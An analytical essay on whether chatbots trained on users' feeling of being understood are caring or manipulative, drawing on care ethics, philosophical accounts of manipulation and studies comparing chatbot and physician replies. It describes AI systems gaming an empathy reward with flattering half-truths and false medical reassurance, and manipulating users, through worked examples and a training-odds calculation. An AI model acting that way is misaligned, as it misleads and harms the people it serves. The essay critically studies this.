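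The fall is hard to interpret. A good listener doesn't answer fury with fury, so a calmer reply may be what empathy requires. But a model whose training favours pleasant language would show the same pattern without any sensitivity to the user. Bollepally and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but had no human ratings to decide between them. They call producing a suitable reply "affective empathy", which usually means sharing another person's feeling, but they make clear that they are describing functions and not experiences.

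A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. To test that, researchers would have to alter the representation and see whether the reply changed. If they replaced the model's representation of the second woman's relief with one of grief, a system that had understood her should answer differently, while one that relied on a stock reply would not. Even this study's ten categories would be too coarse for her case, since they include neither relief nor shame.

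## What care ethics requires

A model could represent a user's feelings accurately and still do nothing useful about them. Care ethicists want more than understanding. They think moral life starts from relations in which one person needs something and another responds, and they ask what makes the response good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* traces the theory mainly to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, who both accused traditional ethics of male bias in the 1980s. Noddings also held that care is incomplete until the recipient recognises it, which seems to support making users the judges of empathy.

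### Noddings's three conditions

Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, begins with the carer, who must be *engrossed* in the other person, taking in how things look and feel to them. Suppose a student tells his teacher that he hates mathematics. The teacher loves it, so she sets out to make him love it too. Noddings objects that the teacher is projecting her own reality onto the student and has begun to manipulate him. An engrossed teacher would first ask herself how it would feel to hate mathematics.

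Some readers mistook engrossment for infatuation, so Noddings later wrote of "attention" instead. In *Complexity in Caring and Empathy* (2010), Noddings thought the change had lost something. A carer's attention is open to whatever the other person feels, whereas a student preparing for a test listens to the teacher to serve a goal the student already has. If a model trained on ratings attends to users at all, it has learned to do so to get higher ratings, much as the student listens to do well on the test.

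The carer must also undergo *motivational displacement*, in which her motivation shifts from her own plans to the other person's needs and projects. Usually, she attends to the other person, feels something close to what they feel, sets her own purposes aside for a while and then responds.

The remaining condition belongs to the recipient. Noddings says that W and X have a caring relation if, and only if,

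1. W cares for X, with the engrossment and motivational displacement described above, and
2. X recognises that W cares for X.

A caring relation exists only if the person cared for recognises the care. If that person is too paranoid to believe in anyone's concern, there is no caring relation, even if the carer did nothing wrong. Recognition doesn't require saying thank you. In *The caring relation in teaching*, Noddings (2012) explains that a student can show he recognises the care by smiling, asking another question or returning to his work with new energy.

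This is a strong reason to find out how users experience a chatbot. But nobody can recognise a concern that isn't there, just as nobody can know something false. If a user wrongly believes that a chatbot cares about him, he feels that he has received empathy, but neither part of the definition is met. His experience can complete the carer's engrossment and displaced motivation, but it can't replace them.

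Noddings also describes a Mr Smith, who pays for his elderly mother's nursing home but never visits her. When someone questions this, he points out that he pays the bills. Noddings thinks he wants "to be credited with caring", and suspects the same of people whose caring responses follow a fixed rule. Whether or not a model wants anything, training on felt empathy rewards it for being credited with caring. The template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in language models' replies is the sort of routine Noddings would suspect.

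Outsiders can't see a carer's motives, so Noddings suggests they look for two signs: whether the action helped, or was reasonably likely to, and whether the carer's responses vary with the person and the circumstances. Neither sign is how the recipient feels. A developer could check a chatbot for both signs without settling what goes on inside it.

Care ethicists disagree about whether care requires the recipient to recognise it. Eva Kittay, who writes about disability and the work of looking after people, agrees with Noddings that it does. She treats "care" as an achievement word like "cure", so an attempt that fails isn't care. In her example, someone waters a plant with vinegar, thinking it is water, and the plant dies, so the person hasn't cared for it. Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, accepts that good intentions aren't enough but denies that the recipient must notice the care.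 Doctors can cure a comatose patient's pneumonia without the patient ever knowing. Recipients also sometimes pretend to feel cared for, to spare the feelings of someone who tried. Bennett prefers to say that care comes in degrees, and that a recipient's response helps carers to improve it. On this view, felt empathy is useful evidence about care but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

### A man who wants to hear that it's nothing

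A 56-year-old man writes to a chatbot at two in the morning. He has been passing blood for three weeks. His father died of bowel cancer, but he is sure this is only piles, and he wants to hear that it's nothing so he can sleep. The cause may well be harmless, but he needs a doctor to check.

One possible reply is: "That sounds so frightening, especially at this hour. It's almost always nothing serious, so try to get some rest." He feels understood and rates it five out of five. Another reply acknowledges that his father's death must make this harder, says that piles are a common cause but only an examination can rule out others, and asks what has kept him from calling his doctor. He rates this reply three out of five and is still awake at 4 a.m.

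Noddings would call comfort his *expressed* need and the appointment an *assumed* need, one that somebody else thinks he has. Noddings is wary of carers who act only on assumed needs, and describes teachers who work hard for their students but ignore what the students tell them and say "Some day you'll thank me for this!" A chatbot that brushed aside the man's fear and ordered him to a doctor would make the same mistake. But in *Caring in education*, Noddings says that caring about what people want doesn't mean always approving of it. A carer who can't give someone what they ask for should still reply in a way that keeps the conversation open. Here, that means accepting the man's fear as understandable without endorsing his belief that nothing is wrong. His disappointment wouldn't necessarily make the relationship uncaring, because Noddings (2008) allows a relationship to count as caring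 if most of its encounters are.

### What a rating registers

The political theorist Joan Tronto gives a more practical account. She and Berenice Fisher divided care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work and receiving the care. In *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto derives a moral quality from each phase. The table applies these qualities to the man's case.

| Quality | What it involves | What the man needs | What his rating registers |
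|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Noticing that someone has a need | Someone notices both the fear and the bleeding | Whether he felt noticed, but not whether the reply missed a danger he had played down |
| Responsibility | Taking on the need and deciding how to meet it | Someone makes sure he can see a doctor and finds out whether he did | Very little, since this happens after the conversation |
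| Competence | Doing the work of care well | The reply reflects sound medical knowledge | Whether the advice sounded right to him |
| Responsiveness | Attending to how the recipient responds | Someone asks whether he has booked an appointment, and tries another approach if he hasn't | His first reaction, before he has acted on the reply |

Tronto's reason for including the recipient's response also supports asking users for ratings. In *Defining Care* (2008), Tronto says this response is the only way to know whether care has met a need, because carers can misjudge what people need or how they want help. For example, a volunteer may think it kind to feed a woman with limited mobility who would rather feed herself, even if it takes longer.

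However, a response can be more than a rating, and it can come at any time. If the man rings his doctor in the morning, that is also a response, and it is more informative than a rating. Bennett points out that Tronto later allowed other people to assess whether care had worked, especially when the recipient can't respond. A doctor could read the transcript to judge whether the care was competent, and a developer could message the man a week later to ask whether he had made an appointment. A developer who followed Tronto would collect both kinds of evidence as well as the rating.

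According to *Values in Good Caring Relations* (Randall, 2018), the philosopher Virginia Held proposed a longer list of the values of care: attentiveness, empathy, mutual concern, sensitivity, responsiveness, taking responsibility and trustworthiness. Randall thinks Held overlooked competence and respect. Empathy is one of seven values, or nine with Randall's additions, so a perfect empathy score would leave most of the list unexamined. The PETS item on trust doesn't measure trustworthiness either.

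The man can't judge the advice well for the same reason that he needs it. Noddings quotes the philosopher Martin Buber telling Carl Rogers that a client comes for help and cannot see the therapist as the therapist sees him. Jesenková (2025), in *The Relationship of Care and Power*, notes that feminist care ethicists regard dependence and vulnerability as part of caring relations, and as openings for the abuse of power. Users who depend heavily on a chatbot may therefore be the least able to correct it through their ratings, which matters if the chatbot is trained on their reactions.

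### Whether anyone has to be listening

Noddings's definition requires the recipient to recognise the carer's concern, and Misselhorn thinks that someone also has to recognise the recipient. Writing in The Conversation about care and psychotherapy, Misselhorn argues that people who suffer have a moral claim to be heard by someone who can really understand them. In Misselhorn's view, giving them a simulation instead treats them as objects, because it assumes that it doesn't matter whether anybody is listening. Misselhorn adds that handing loneliness and mental disorders over to machines distracts people from the social causes of these problems.

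High ratings wouldn't answer this argument, because patients would still have a claim to be heard even if they all felt understood. The argument is strongest when an institution takes away a person who would have listened. It is weaker for the man with the bleeding, who chose to write to a chatbot at an hour when he had nobody to ring. Talking to a human doesn't guarantee recognition either. Noddings tells of parents who asked a school to move their very bright daughter up a year. The staff smiled and said "We understand", but treated them as typical pushy parents.

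Meacham and Studley, in *Care is in the Air*, deny that care has to involve inner states. They set a minimum standard for a medical robot to help create an "environment of care". The robot's behaviour must show attention and an appropriate response to signs of vulnerability, and it must give people a reasonable expectation that both will continue. They point out that people have no access to one another's inner states, yet create environments of care with each other and with some animals. They conclude that there is no reason to exclude a robot that behaves in the right ways.

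On its own, this argument has the same gap as Turing's, since it is only about evidence. Meacham and Studley therefore make a more radical claim, that the meaning of care arises in the behaviour between the participants. They quote the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who says that when a man shouts and gesticulates in anger, the anger is in the room, between him and the other person, and not behind his gestures. If care is like this, a robot that behaves caringly isn't imitating something that happens elsewhere.

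Noddings thought attitudes could matter in ways that behaviour doesn't capture, and cited research on parents as partial support. Researchers had found few differences in child-rearing practices between accepting and rejecting parents, but the children of the two groups behaved differently. This is weak evidence, because the parents may have differed in tone of voice or facial expression, which a comparison of practices could miss. The parents' behaviour would then explain the difference in their children. Some parents may also have become rejecting because their children were difficult.

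Critics of care robots, such as Robert and Linda Sparrow, object that patients who feel cared for by a robot are deluded. Meacham and Studley reply that the patients' emotions are real, and that human carers pretend too. A nurse may put on a soothing voice for a frightened child whatever she feels. But she is pretending only to be calm or tender. She may still want the child to recover, and she can still notice that something is wrong and act. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) considers a machine that pretends to care deceptive, and therefore a problem unless the benefits are large enough, but asks whether feeling cared for by a machine might sometimes be progress.

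Meacham and Studley believe their view is compatible with Tronto's requirements of attentiveness, competence and responsiveness. Responsibility is harder to accommodate, because it may require that a carer can face sanctions, which may mean nothing to a machine with no concern for its own existence. They suggest dropping the sanctions requirement, since a reasonable expectation that the care will continue serves the same purpose. That expectation isn't enough for the man with the bleeding, because he can expect the chatbot to answer whenever he writes, but nobody will ask why if he stops writing.

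Meacham and Studley's standard is also stricter than felt empathy, because it requires an appropriate response and a reasonable expectation, and a user can be wrong about both. In the reply that the man rated five, the chatbot responded to his fear but told him not to worry about a symptom that needed an examination. That reply would fail their test regardless of what the chatbot felt.

### Who the carer is

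If a model can't take responsibility, someone else might. Suppose two services send the man the same careful reply, the one he rated three. One is a general-purpose chatbot. The other belongs to his doctor's surgery, where a nurse sees the conversation in the morning and rings him at nine. He would give both replies the same rating at two in the morning, because the nurse would not yet have seen the conversation.

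On Noddings's account, neither the model nor its developers fit the role of carer well. The model receives the man's words, but it is doubtful whether it has any motivation to displace. The developers have motives and may wish their users well, but they never encounter the man. Noddings distinguishes this general goodwill, or "caring about" people, from caring for a particular person. The nurse who rings could meet all three conditions.

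Tronto is more willing to count an institution as the carer, because she rejects the assumption that care takes place between two individuals. She and Fisher define care as everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. The surgery could be the carer in this sense, with the chatbot doing part of the work and the nurse doing the rest. A company that only sells a chatbot has a weaker claim to be the carer, because Tronto lists marketing a new product among the activities that are not care, though she accepts that some activities have both a caring aim and another aim.

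Dividing the work creates a risk that Tronto calls "privileged irresponsibility". People who arrange or pay for care often feel no need to supervise it, and recipients can't complain to them because someone else provided it. If someone complained about a hospital's chatbot, the hospital could blame the developer, and the developer could blame the hospital's setup. Tronto's account implies that the hospital and the developer should agree beforehand on who follows up a conversation like this man's.

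Noddings describes how good intentions can fade in institutions. A person who thinks "I must do something" joins a group that thinks "Something must be done". The group writes rules, and its staff start to focus on the formal requirements, until caring disappears and "only its illusion remains". A target for felt empathy could become such a requirement. Staff who chase a target may still respond to the patient in front of them, but training a model on the score alone does not separately reward it for doing so.

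### What could happen to human care

Montemayor and colleagues worried that calling a machine empathic would lower people's expectations of human care. Frimpong (2025), in *Empathy and the Human-Moment Gaps of AI Chatbots*, develops a similar worry into what he calls empathy displacement theory. He expects some people to confide in chatbots instead of friends or professionals. The man with the bleeding, for example, might no longer tell his wife, who would have made him ring the surgery. Frimpong also expects people who get used to instant, polished replies to find human empathy slow and clumsy, and organisations to spend less on staff who do emotional work. That would leave fewer people to turn to and send more users back to the chatbots.

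This is a conjecture. Frimpong describes the paper as conceptual and does not test the theory. He illustrates it with short, unsourced cases from a hospital, an online university and a bank. In the hospital case, a triage chatbot made the waiting room more efficient but patients felt "unheard". He also claims that empathetic AI can make people less helpful and compassionate towards others, citing a preprint by Zhang and colleagues whose title refers to *unfair* AI.

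Two of the theory's predictions are also hard to reconcile. Frimpong predicts that people will seek less human support when they perceive more empathy in a chatbot. He also predicts that they will be more likely to substitute the chatbot for human support when there is a larger gap between the empathy they expect and what it provides. But users who noticed a large gap would presumably be less inclined to rely on the chatbot. Frimpong accepts that chatbots could instead lead people to seek more human support, if they gave people a first contact and encouraged them to get further help.

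Researchers could test the first prediction fairly easily. Frimpong proposes having participants talk to a neutral chatbot, an empathetic chatbot or a human, then comparing their willingness to contact a doctor, counsellor or friend. Participants can easily say they are willing, so it would be better to record whether they contact anyone.

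## When producing a feeling of being understood is manipulative

A chatbot could wrong a user by the way it makes them feel understood, even if it leaves their friendships intact. Critics often call this manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the definition affects how we judge both the chatbot and its developer.

### A quarrel between a brother and sister

Owen promised to drive his mother to a hospital appointment and forgot. His sister had to leave work to take her, and that evening she called him selfish. He shouted at her and hung up. He told a chatbot the whole story, adding that he was worn out and that his sister was always nagging him. The chatbot replied, "You've been carrying so much, and it hurts to be attacked when you're already exhausted. Your sister could have raised this more kindly." He felt understood, rated the reply five out of five and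 didn't ring his sister.

Everything in the reply may be true, but it is a half-truth because it leaves out his broken promise and his sister's good reason to be angry. Validation would mean accepting his hurt as understandable. This reply goes further and in effect endorses what he did, because he will take it to mean that he did nothing wrong. An honest reply could also accept his hurt, then point out how the afternoon affected his sister and ask what he would like to say to her.

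### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation* (2018), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. Persuaders openly offer reasons or incentives. Coercers leave their victim only one acceptable option, but the victim understands the situation. Manipulators interfere with a person's decision without that person realising it. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people decide.

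Susser and colleagues give two examples about someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one, friends parade martinis in front of the drinker. Susser and colleagues don't count this as manipulation, because the drinker can see what the friends are doing. In the other, friends know that the drinker worries about gaining weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol without revealing why. The drinker stays sober and thinks this is the better choice, but Susser and colleagues say the friends have manipulated the drinker.

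The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that it is unclear how much an influencer has to reveal. A government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets does not explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people act on reliable assumptions, and that smokers can easily guess why the warnings are there. Owen would probably assume that the chatbot left out his sister's side because there was little to be said for it. If it did so because such replies get high ratings, his assumption is wrong and the influence is hidden. The fact that each sentence is true does not rule out manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that even purely informational influence might manipulate people through the choice of what to include.

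### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. People act manipulatively when they try to move someone's levers away from these settings.

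One of Noggle's examples resembles Owen's case. Peter, Paul and Mary plan a picnic, but Mary has to cancel. Paul dislikes Mary, so he tries to make Peter angry with her when only sadness would be appropriate.

What counts as ideal depends on the influencer's own view, just as whether someone is lying depends on what they believe. A friend who thought Owen's sister was being unreasonable could send him the soothing message without manipulating him, but a friend who thought he ought to feel guilty, and sent it to stop him feeling that way, would be manipulating him. Noggle would still call it manipulation if the friend wanted to calm him tonight so that he could face his guilt tomorrow, but allows that this may sometimes be permissible.

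Noggle doesn't object to emotional influence as such. Someone who describes starving children vividly, so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight, isn't manipulating the listener. A chatbot could likewise soothe a groundless fear without manipulating the user. Noggle also denies that manipulation has to be hidden, because people can know that someone is tempting them. For Noggle, the friends with the martinis are manipulating the drinker if they believe the drinker has most reason to abstain, but the friends who post the articles are not. Susser and colleagues reach the opposite verdict on each group of friends.

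### Careless influence

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, also denies that manipulation must be hidden. In one example, an employee openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that the colleague will lose a promotion. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a car dealer's trick would not count as manipulation when the customer saw through it, but whether the dealer acted manipulatively should depend on what the dealer did.

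In Klenk's view, a manipulator has two features:

- The manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they have to do, think or feel it.

This makes manipulation careless influence, which is not always wrong. Parents often steer small children without trying to show them reasons.

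The chatbot's reply gives Owen some reason to feel less guilty, since exhaustion is a partial excuse. But if the chatbot would have sent whatever soothed him, it was careless in Klenk's sense. Klenk suspected in 2021 that machines could not aim to reveal reasons, because most could not grasp even cause and effect. Today's language models can give Owen several good reasons to ring his sister, so it is more useful to ask whether their training rewards them for doing so.

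### Criteria for a system that may have no aims

Noggle and Klenk both define manipulation by the manipulator's aims, and it is debatable whether a language model has any. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four criteria that researchers might apply anyway: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal diagram. If one arrow runs from the reply to the user's state of mind, and another runs from there to the reward, the system has an incentive to influence that state of mind. A reward for felt empathy creates this path by design.

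A system can have an incentive without acting on it, so Carroll and colleagues consider intent separately. They say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and stress that this implies nothing about whether it has a mind. One proposed test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. For instance, a researcher could tell the model that Owen gives top ratings to people who point out his mistakes. If the model then mentioned the broken promise, this would be some evidence that it had earlier left the promise out to please him.

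Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues discuss several ways to define harm. One compares how the person fared with how they would have fared otherwise. By that definition, the reply harmed Owen if he would have made peace with his sister without it, but he might have sulked anyway. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, although an experiment could compare average outcomes in two large groups.

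Carroll and colleagues do not combine the criteria into a single definition. Incentive alone would be too broad a test, because software that orders maths exercises so that students learn more would count as manipulative. Without the intent criterion, behaviour that a system had tried only once, at random, would also count.

### Where the accounts disagree

If the chatbot has aims in this functional sense and has registered that Owen is at fault, the three philosophical accounts lead to the same conclusion about the original reply but differ on some variations of it.

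| What the chatbot does | Hidden influence | Leading astray | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the half-truth to raise his rating | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Announces that it will take his side to cheer him up, then sends the half-truth | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Mentions how much siblings matter in old age, hiding its aim of getting him to apologise | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative, if it chose the remark to show him a reason |
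| Sends the honest reply, but only because he rates candour highly | Manipulative, if he can't tell why it did so | Not manipulative | Manipulative |

In the last row, a chatbot that tells Owen the truth is still manipulative on Klenk's account. Klenk accepts that the account is broad and covers very many sales conversations, which is one reason not to treat all manipulation as wrong. Noggle's narrower account comes closer to what most people would object to, which is that the chatbot left Owen with a worse understanding of his own quarrel.

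Finding that Owen was manipulated also doesn't show that he has lost control of his decisions. Susser and colleagues think manipulation undermines autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests could show that manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

### The developer's choice

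The developer never reads Owen's message. Months earlier, she decided to reward the model for how understood users felt, however it produced that feeling.

On the hidden-influence account, whether the developer is manipulating users depends largely on what they know. She could publish her choice of reward, but few people in Owen's position would have read about it. On Noggle's account, she would not be manipulating users if she sincerely believed that those who feel understood usually have been. This would be true even if she foresaw that some replies would mislead people, because foreseeing this is different from intending it. Noggle allows other criticisms of people who influence others sincerely but badly, and negligence would be an obvious one here. Carroll and colleagues cite a stricter view from the philosopher Marcia Baron, on which pursuing an aim while being reckless about how one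 achieves it is enough for manipulation.

Klenk's account fits the developer best. Klenk suggests asking whether the designers of Headspace, a meditation app, would have chosen its notifications even if these gave users no reason to meditate. If so, the notifications are manipulative. Klenk's paper reverses the yes and the no here, but its definition makes the meaning clear. The developer could ask herself whether she would keep her reward if she learned that misleading replies made users feel just as understood. If she would, she is careless in Klenk's sense. She isn't careless if she chose ratings as the best available sign that the model had understood people, and would replace them if she learned otherwise. That defence weakens as evidence accumulates that a model can get high ratings without understanding people.

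Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems whether or not the systems have anything like intent.

### Why the cheaper route might win

The argument that such a reward encourages manipulation has five steps.

1. The reward depends only on how understood the user feels.
2. For some messages, an honest reply and a misleading one can make the user feel equally understood.
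3. The reward therefore ranks those two replies equally.
4. The misleading reply is cheaper, meaning that the model can produce the feeling more easily or reliably with it.
5. Training therefore makes misleading replies more common, unless something else prevents this.

The developer's choice makes the first step true, and the third follows from the first two. The second and fourth steps are empirical, as is whether anything else prevents the result.

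The last step needs care, because a tie doesn't by itself favour the misleading reply. Under a standard form of the penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal result of training for two replies to the same message is

odds of misleading over honest after training = odds before × exp((r_M − r_H)/β),

where r_M and r_H are the average rewards of the misleading and honest replies, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay the same.

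When two replies can get the same rating, training favours the one that gets it more reliably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either reply can get a five from someone like Owen. The soothing one gets it 90% of the time and the honest one 60%, and each gets a three otherwise. Their averages are 4.8 and 4.2. If β is 0.3, training multiplies the odds of the soothing reply by e², or about 7.4. A model that originally soothed people like Owen 20% of the time would then do so 65% of the time. One that started at 1% would reach only 7%, so starting with an honest model gives some protection. A stronger penalty or a separate reward for accuracy would add more protection.

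The fourth step is plausible for Owen. To write the honest reply, a model has to work out who was at fault and then say so without making him feel judged. The soothing reply requires neither. But some users dislike flattery, and the honest reply may be more reliable for them. Carroll and colleagues think that models trained on human approval probably have an incentive to win it by any means possible, unless something constrains them. They mention that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, perhaps because this tone fooled the people who rated them. Experiments in which models learned to target susceptible users provide more direct evidence than this conjecture about one habit.

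### Guilt that Owen needs

Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) argue in *Computer says "No"* that chatbots should not try to regulate users' emotions at all, which is a broader conclusion than that of the five-step argument. They start from the claim that painful emotions are useful. Grief can show people, and their friends, how much they valued what they lost. Anger at a boss who denies someone a promotion because of their gender can move a colleague to complain. A chatbot that soothes such feelings merely because they hurt acts as an "emotional pacifier".

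They describe four ways in which an emotion can go wrong:

- It may not fit its object, like pride in a nephew's maths results when the nephew cheated.
- It may rest on bad reasons, like a fear of tsunamis based on the belief that they cause genetic mutations.
- It may be imprudent, like showing anger to someone with a gun.
- It may be morally objectionable, like delight in another person's pain.

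Owen's guilt passes all four tests. It fits what he did, he has good evidence for it, and it might lead him to apologise. The soothing reply removes a feeling he has reason to keep.

Curry and Cercas Curry add that a good friend considers a person's character. The friend might encourage anger in someone who rarely stands up for themselves, and play down the pride of someone inclined to arrogance, even if it is deserved this time. They think a chatbot cannot understand emotions well enough to make these judgements, and that nobody can hold it accountable when it gets them wrong.

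This shows that regulating emotions takes judgement, but not that a machine can never have enough of it. Researchers can test how well models judge whether an emotion fits, and the answer may have changed since 2022. Developers can also take responsibility for a system that can't take it itself. A chatbot can't easily avoid affecting emotions either, since refusing to discuss the quarrel might leave Owen feeling worse. The argument is stronger against the reward than against every empathetic chatbot. A score for felt empathy doesn't measure whether Owen's guilt was fitting, so training on that score alone doesn't reward a model for finding out.

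### The comparison with bedside manner

Doctors also learn to make people feel understood, and hospitals survey patients about how well they do it. Larson and Yao (2005), in *Clinical empathy as emotional labor in the patient-physician relationship*, urge doctors to recognise that managing emotions is part of their work, and to practise two acting techniques. The University of Washington's *acting techniques may help doctors empathize with their patients* (2005) describes these as deep acting, in which doctors use imagination and emotional memories to produce real empathy for the patient, and surface acting, in which they show emotions they don't feel. Larson and Yao contend that doctors who engage in empathy heal more effectively and find their work more satisfying.

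*Clinical Empathy as Emotional Labor in Medical Work* (Vinson and Underman, 2025) reports that medical schools increasingly teach students to greet patients, sit beside them, make eye contact and put a comforting hand on their shoulder. If this is acceptable, it seems unfair to call a chatbot manipulative for choosing its words for the same purpose.

The comparison does show that deliberate warmth need not be manipulative. Like the nurse who puts on a soothing voice, a doctor who acts concerned may really want what is best for the patient. Her warmth may also help the patient describe symptoms and take in advice, which would satisfy Klenk. But a doctor must also examine the patient, and she can lose her licence for telling a man with a dangerous symptom that he is fine. A doctor whose pay and training depended entirely on patients' ratings would be a closer match for a model trained only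 on felt empathy, and few people would trust her. The comparison therefore supports rewarding felt empathy alongside accuracy and safety, but not by itself.

Klenk's objection may also apply to some bedside manner. Vinson and Underman argue that consumerism and the growth of corporate medicine prompted the shift towards clinical empathy. If a clinic teaches warmth only to keep its customers, the objection applies to the clinic.

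### What disclosure would reveal

Another defence is that users know they are talking to a machine. *Processed Empathy* (O'Driscoll and Dechant, 2026), which is strongly critical of AI companions, calls for interfaces to make this obvious through visual, verbal or behavioural cues.

Facchin and Zanotti (2024), in *Affective Artificial Agents as sui generis Affective Artifacts*, suspect that such cues may interfere with what makes these systems work. They argue that a system designed to influence emotions, such as the companion chatbot Replika, needs "emotional transparency". Users have to stop noticing that the system feels nothing, much as people look through a clean window without noticing the glass. Someone who confides in a virtual friend about losing a job wants sympathy, and the exchange fails if the friend replies with a list of ways to save on groceries. Regulators use "transparency"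 for nearly the opposite requirement, that users should know they are dealing with a machine and understand its limits. Facchin and Zanotti leave open whether one system can meet both requirements.

They accept that most users know the emotions are simulated. Citing the philosopher Henrik Sætra, they suggest that a kind of deception can remain, because users can't help reacting as if the emotions were real. But people can react involuntarily without holding a false belief, as when they cry at a film without thinking that the actors are dying. A chatbot's reply, unlike a film, can also include a claim about who was to blame for Owen's quarrel.

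In 2020, the philosopher John Danaher distinguished between a robot that misleads people about the outside world, one that appears to have an inner state it lacks, and one that conceals a capacity or state it does have. He argued that the mere appearance of an inner state is not best thought of as deception, and that concealment is a form of betrayal. A chatbot that tells Owen "I really care about you" would appear to have an inner state. Its half-truth misleads him about the outside world, and if it also conceals that it selects replies for their ratings, that is closer to betrayal. A label saying "I am an AI" corrects only the appearance of feeling, which Danaher considered the least troubling of the three.

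Disclosure can be more specific. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface for exposing a model's manipulative tactics, and uses shifts in users' beliefs to evaluate whether the interface counters those tactics. To help Owen, such an interface would have to point out that the reply ignored his broken promise. On the hidden-influence account, that would end the manipulation. But the interface would only be adding what the honest reply contained, and the developer could have rewarded that reply in the first place.

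### Comfort that people ask for

Owen might have written, "Just be on my side tonight." Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence and meaningfully assent to it have been persuaded, not manipulated. This seems right for much of the comfort people ask for, such as when a friend agrees to save the criticism for the morning.

Owen's consent has limits, though. He asked for company while he was in a bad mood, and may not have agreed to come away believing that his sister was unreasonable. A chatbot could respect his request by saying that it won't discuss who was right for now, and then keeping to that. The half-truth takes a position on his sister's conduct. Owen also can't meaningfully consent to a method of influence he doesn't know about, such as selecting replies for their ratings.

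Carroll and colleagues discuss a way to check for consent in recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. Developers could ask users in advance how they want a system to influence them, then ask afterwards whether they approve of the change. A chatbot's developer could ask Owen the second question a week after the quarrel. His answer would be better evidence of consent than the rating of five he gave that evening, but it would not cover his sister, who is also harmed and has not consented.

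## Studies that rate AI replies against physicians' replies

Researchers have collected replies to thousands of real messages, many of them about health. In a typical study, a chatbot and a doctor answer the same question, and raters who don't know which is which score both replies for empathy. The chatbot's reply usually scores higher. How much this should encourage anyone who defines empathy by behaviour depends on what the doctors were doing when they wrote their replies and on who rated them.

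### Volunteers against ChatGPT

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) started this line of research. Ayers and colleagues drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions. Each question had a reply from a physician whose credentials the moderators had checked. In December 2022, Ayers and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals from a team of five read each question with both replies, in random order and without giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". They chose the better reply and rated "the empathy or bedside manner provided" in each from 1 to 5.

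The three raters' average score was at least 4 ("empathetic") for 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies and 4.6% of the physicians' replies. The mean score was 3.65 for ChatGPT and 2.15 for the physicians. The raters also preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of their evaluations and thought its information was better.

One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT wrote that it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, listed symptoms that would need urgent attention and added that blindness was unlikely. The physician's reply scored 2.33 for empathy and ChatGPT's scored 4.67.

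The physicians were unpaid and replying to strangers on a public forum. A doctor in a clinic usually knows the patient, can ask questions and is accountable for the advice. The study is therefore weak evidence of how empathetic doctors are towards their own patients. If Perry is right that people value empathy partly for the effort behind it, the ratings also missed something in the physicians' favour, because the raters scored only the wording and the physicians, unlike ChatGPT, had given up free time to help.

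The five raters were also co-authors. They did not know the source of each reply, but they knew what the study was about, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased them.

### Whether longer replies simply look kinder

The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211, so raters may have mistaken length for empathy. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at physicians' replies of above-median length, raters still preferred ChatGPT's in 71.4% of evaluations, and in 62.0% when they looked only at the longest quarter. ChatGPT's advantage was smaller against longer replies, but physicians who write more may also take more care in other ways.

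Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, tried to remove the difference in length. They took 200 cancer questions from the same forum and told three chatbots to keep to 125 words, the physicians' average. GPT-3.5 averaged 136 words, GPT-4 averaged 140 and Claude averaged 198. Six cancer and palliative care specialists gave the physicians' replies a mean empathy score of 2.43, compared with 3.17 for GPT-3.5 and 3.28 for GPT-4.

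This control is incomplete because it matched the average lengths of the replies, not the lengths of the two replies to each question. The physicians' replies varied far more in length, so some chatbot replies were probably still compared with much shorter ones. In a small study of questions about breast reconstruction, full-length ChatGPT replies scored significantly higher than clinicians' replies, but brief ChatGPT replies did not. Length seems to explain part of the gap, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't explain all of it.

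### Fifteen studies together

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* reviews 15 such comparisons from 2023 and 2024, including those by Ayers, Chen and their colleagues. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the humans. The two exceptions concerned dermatology.

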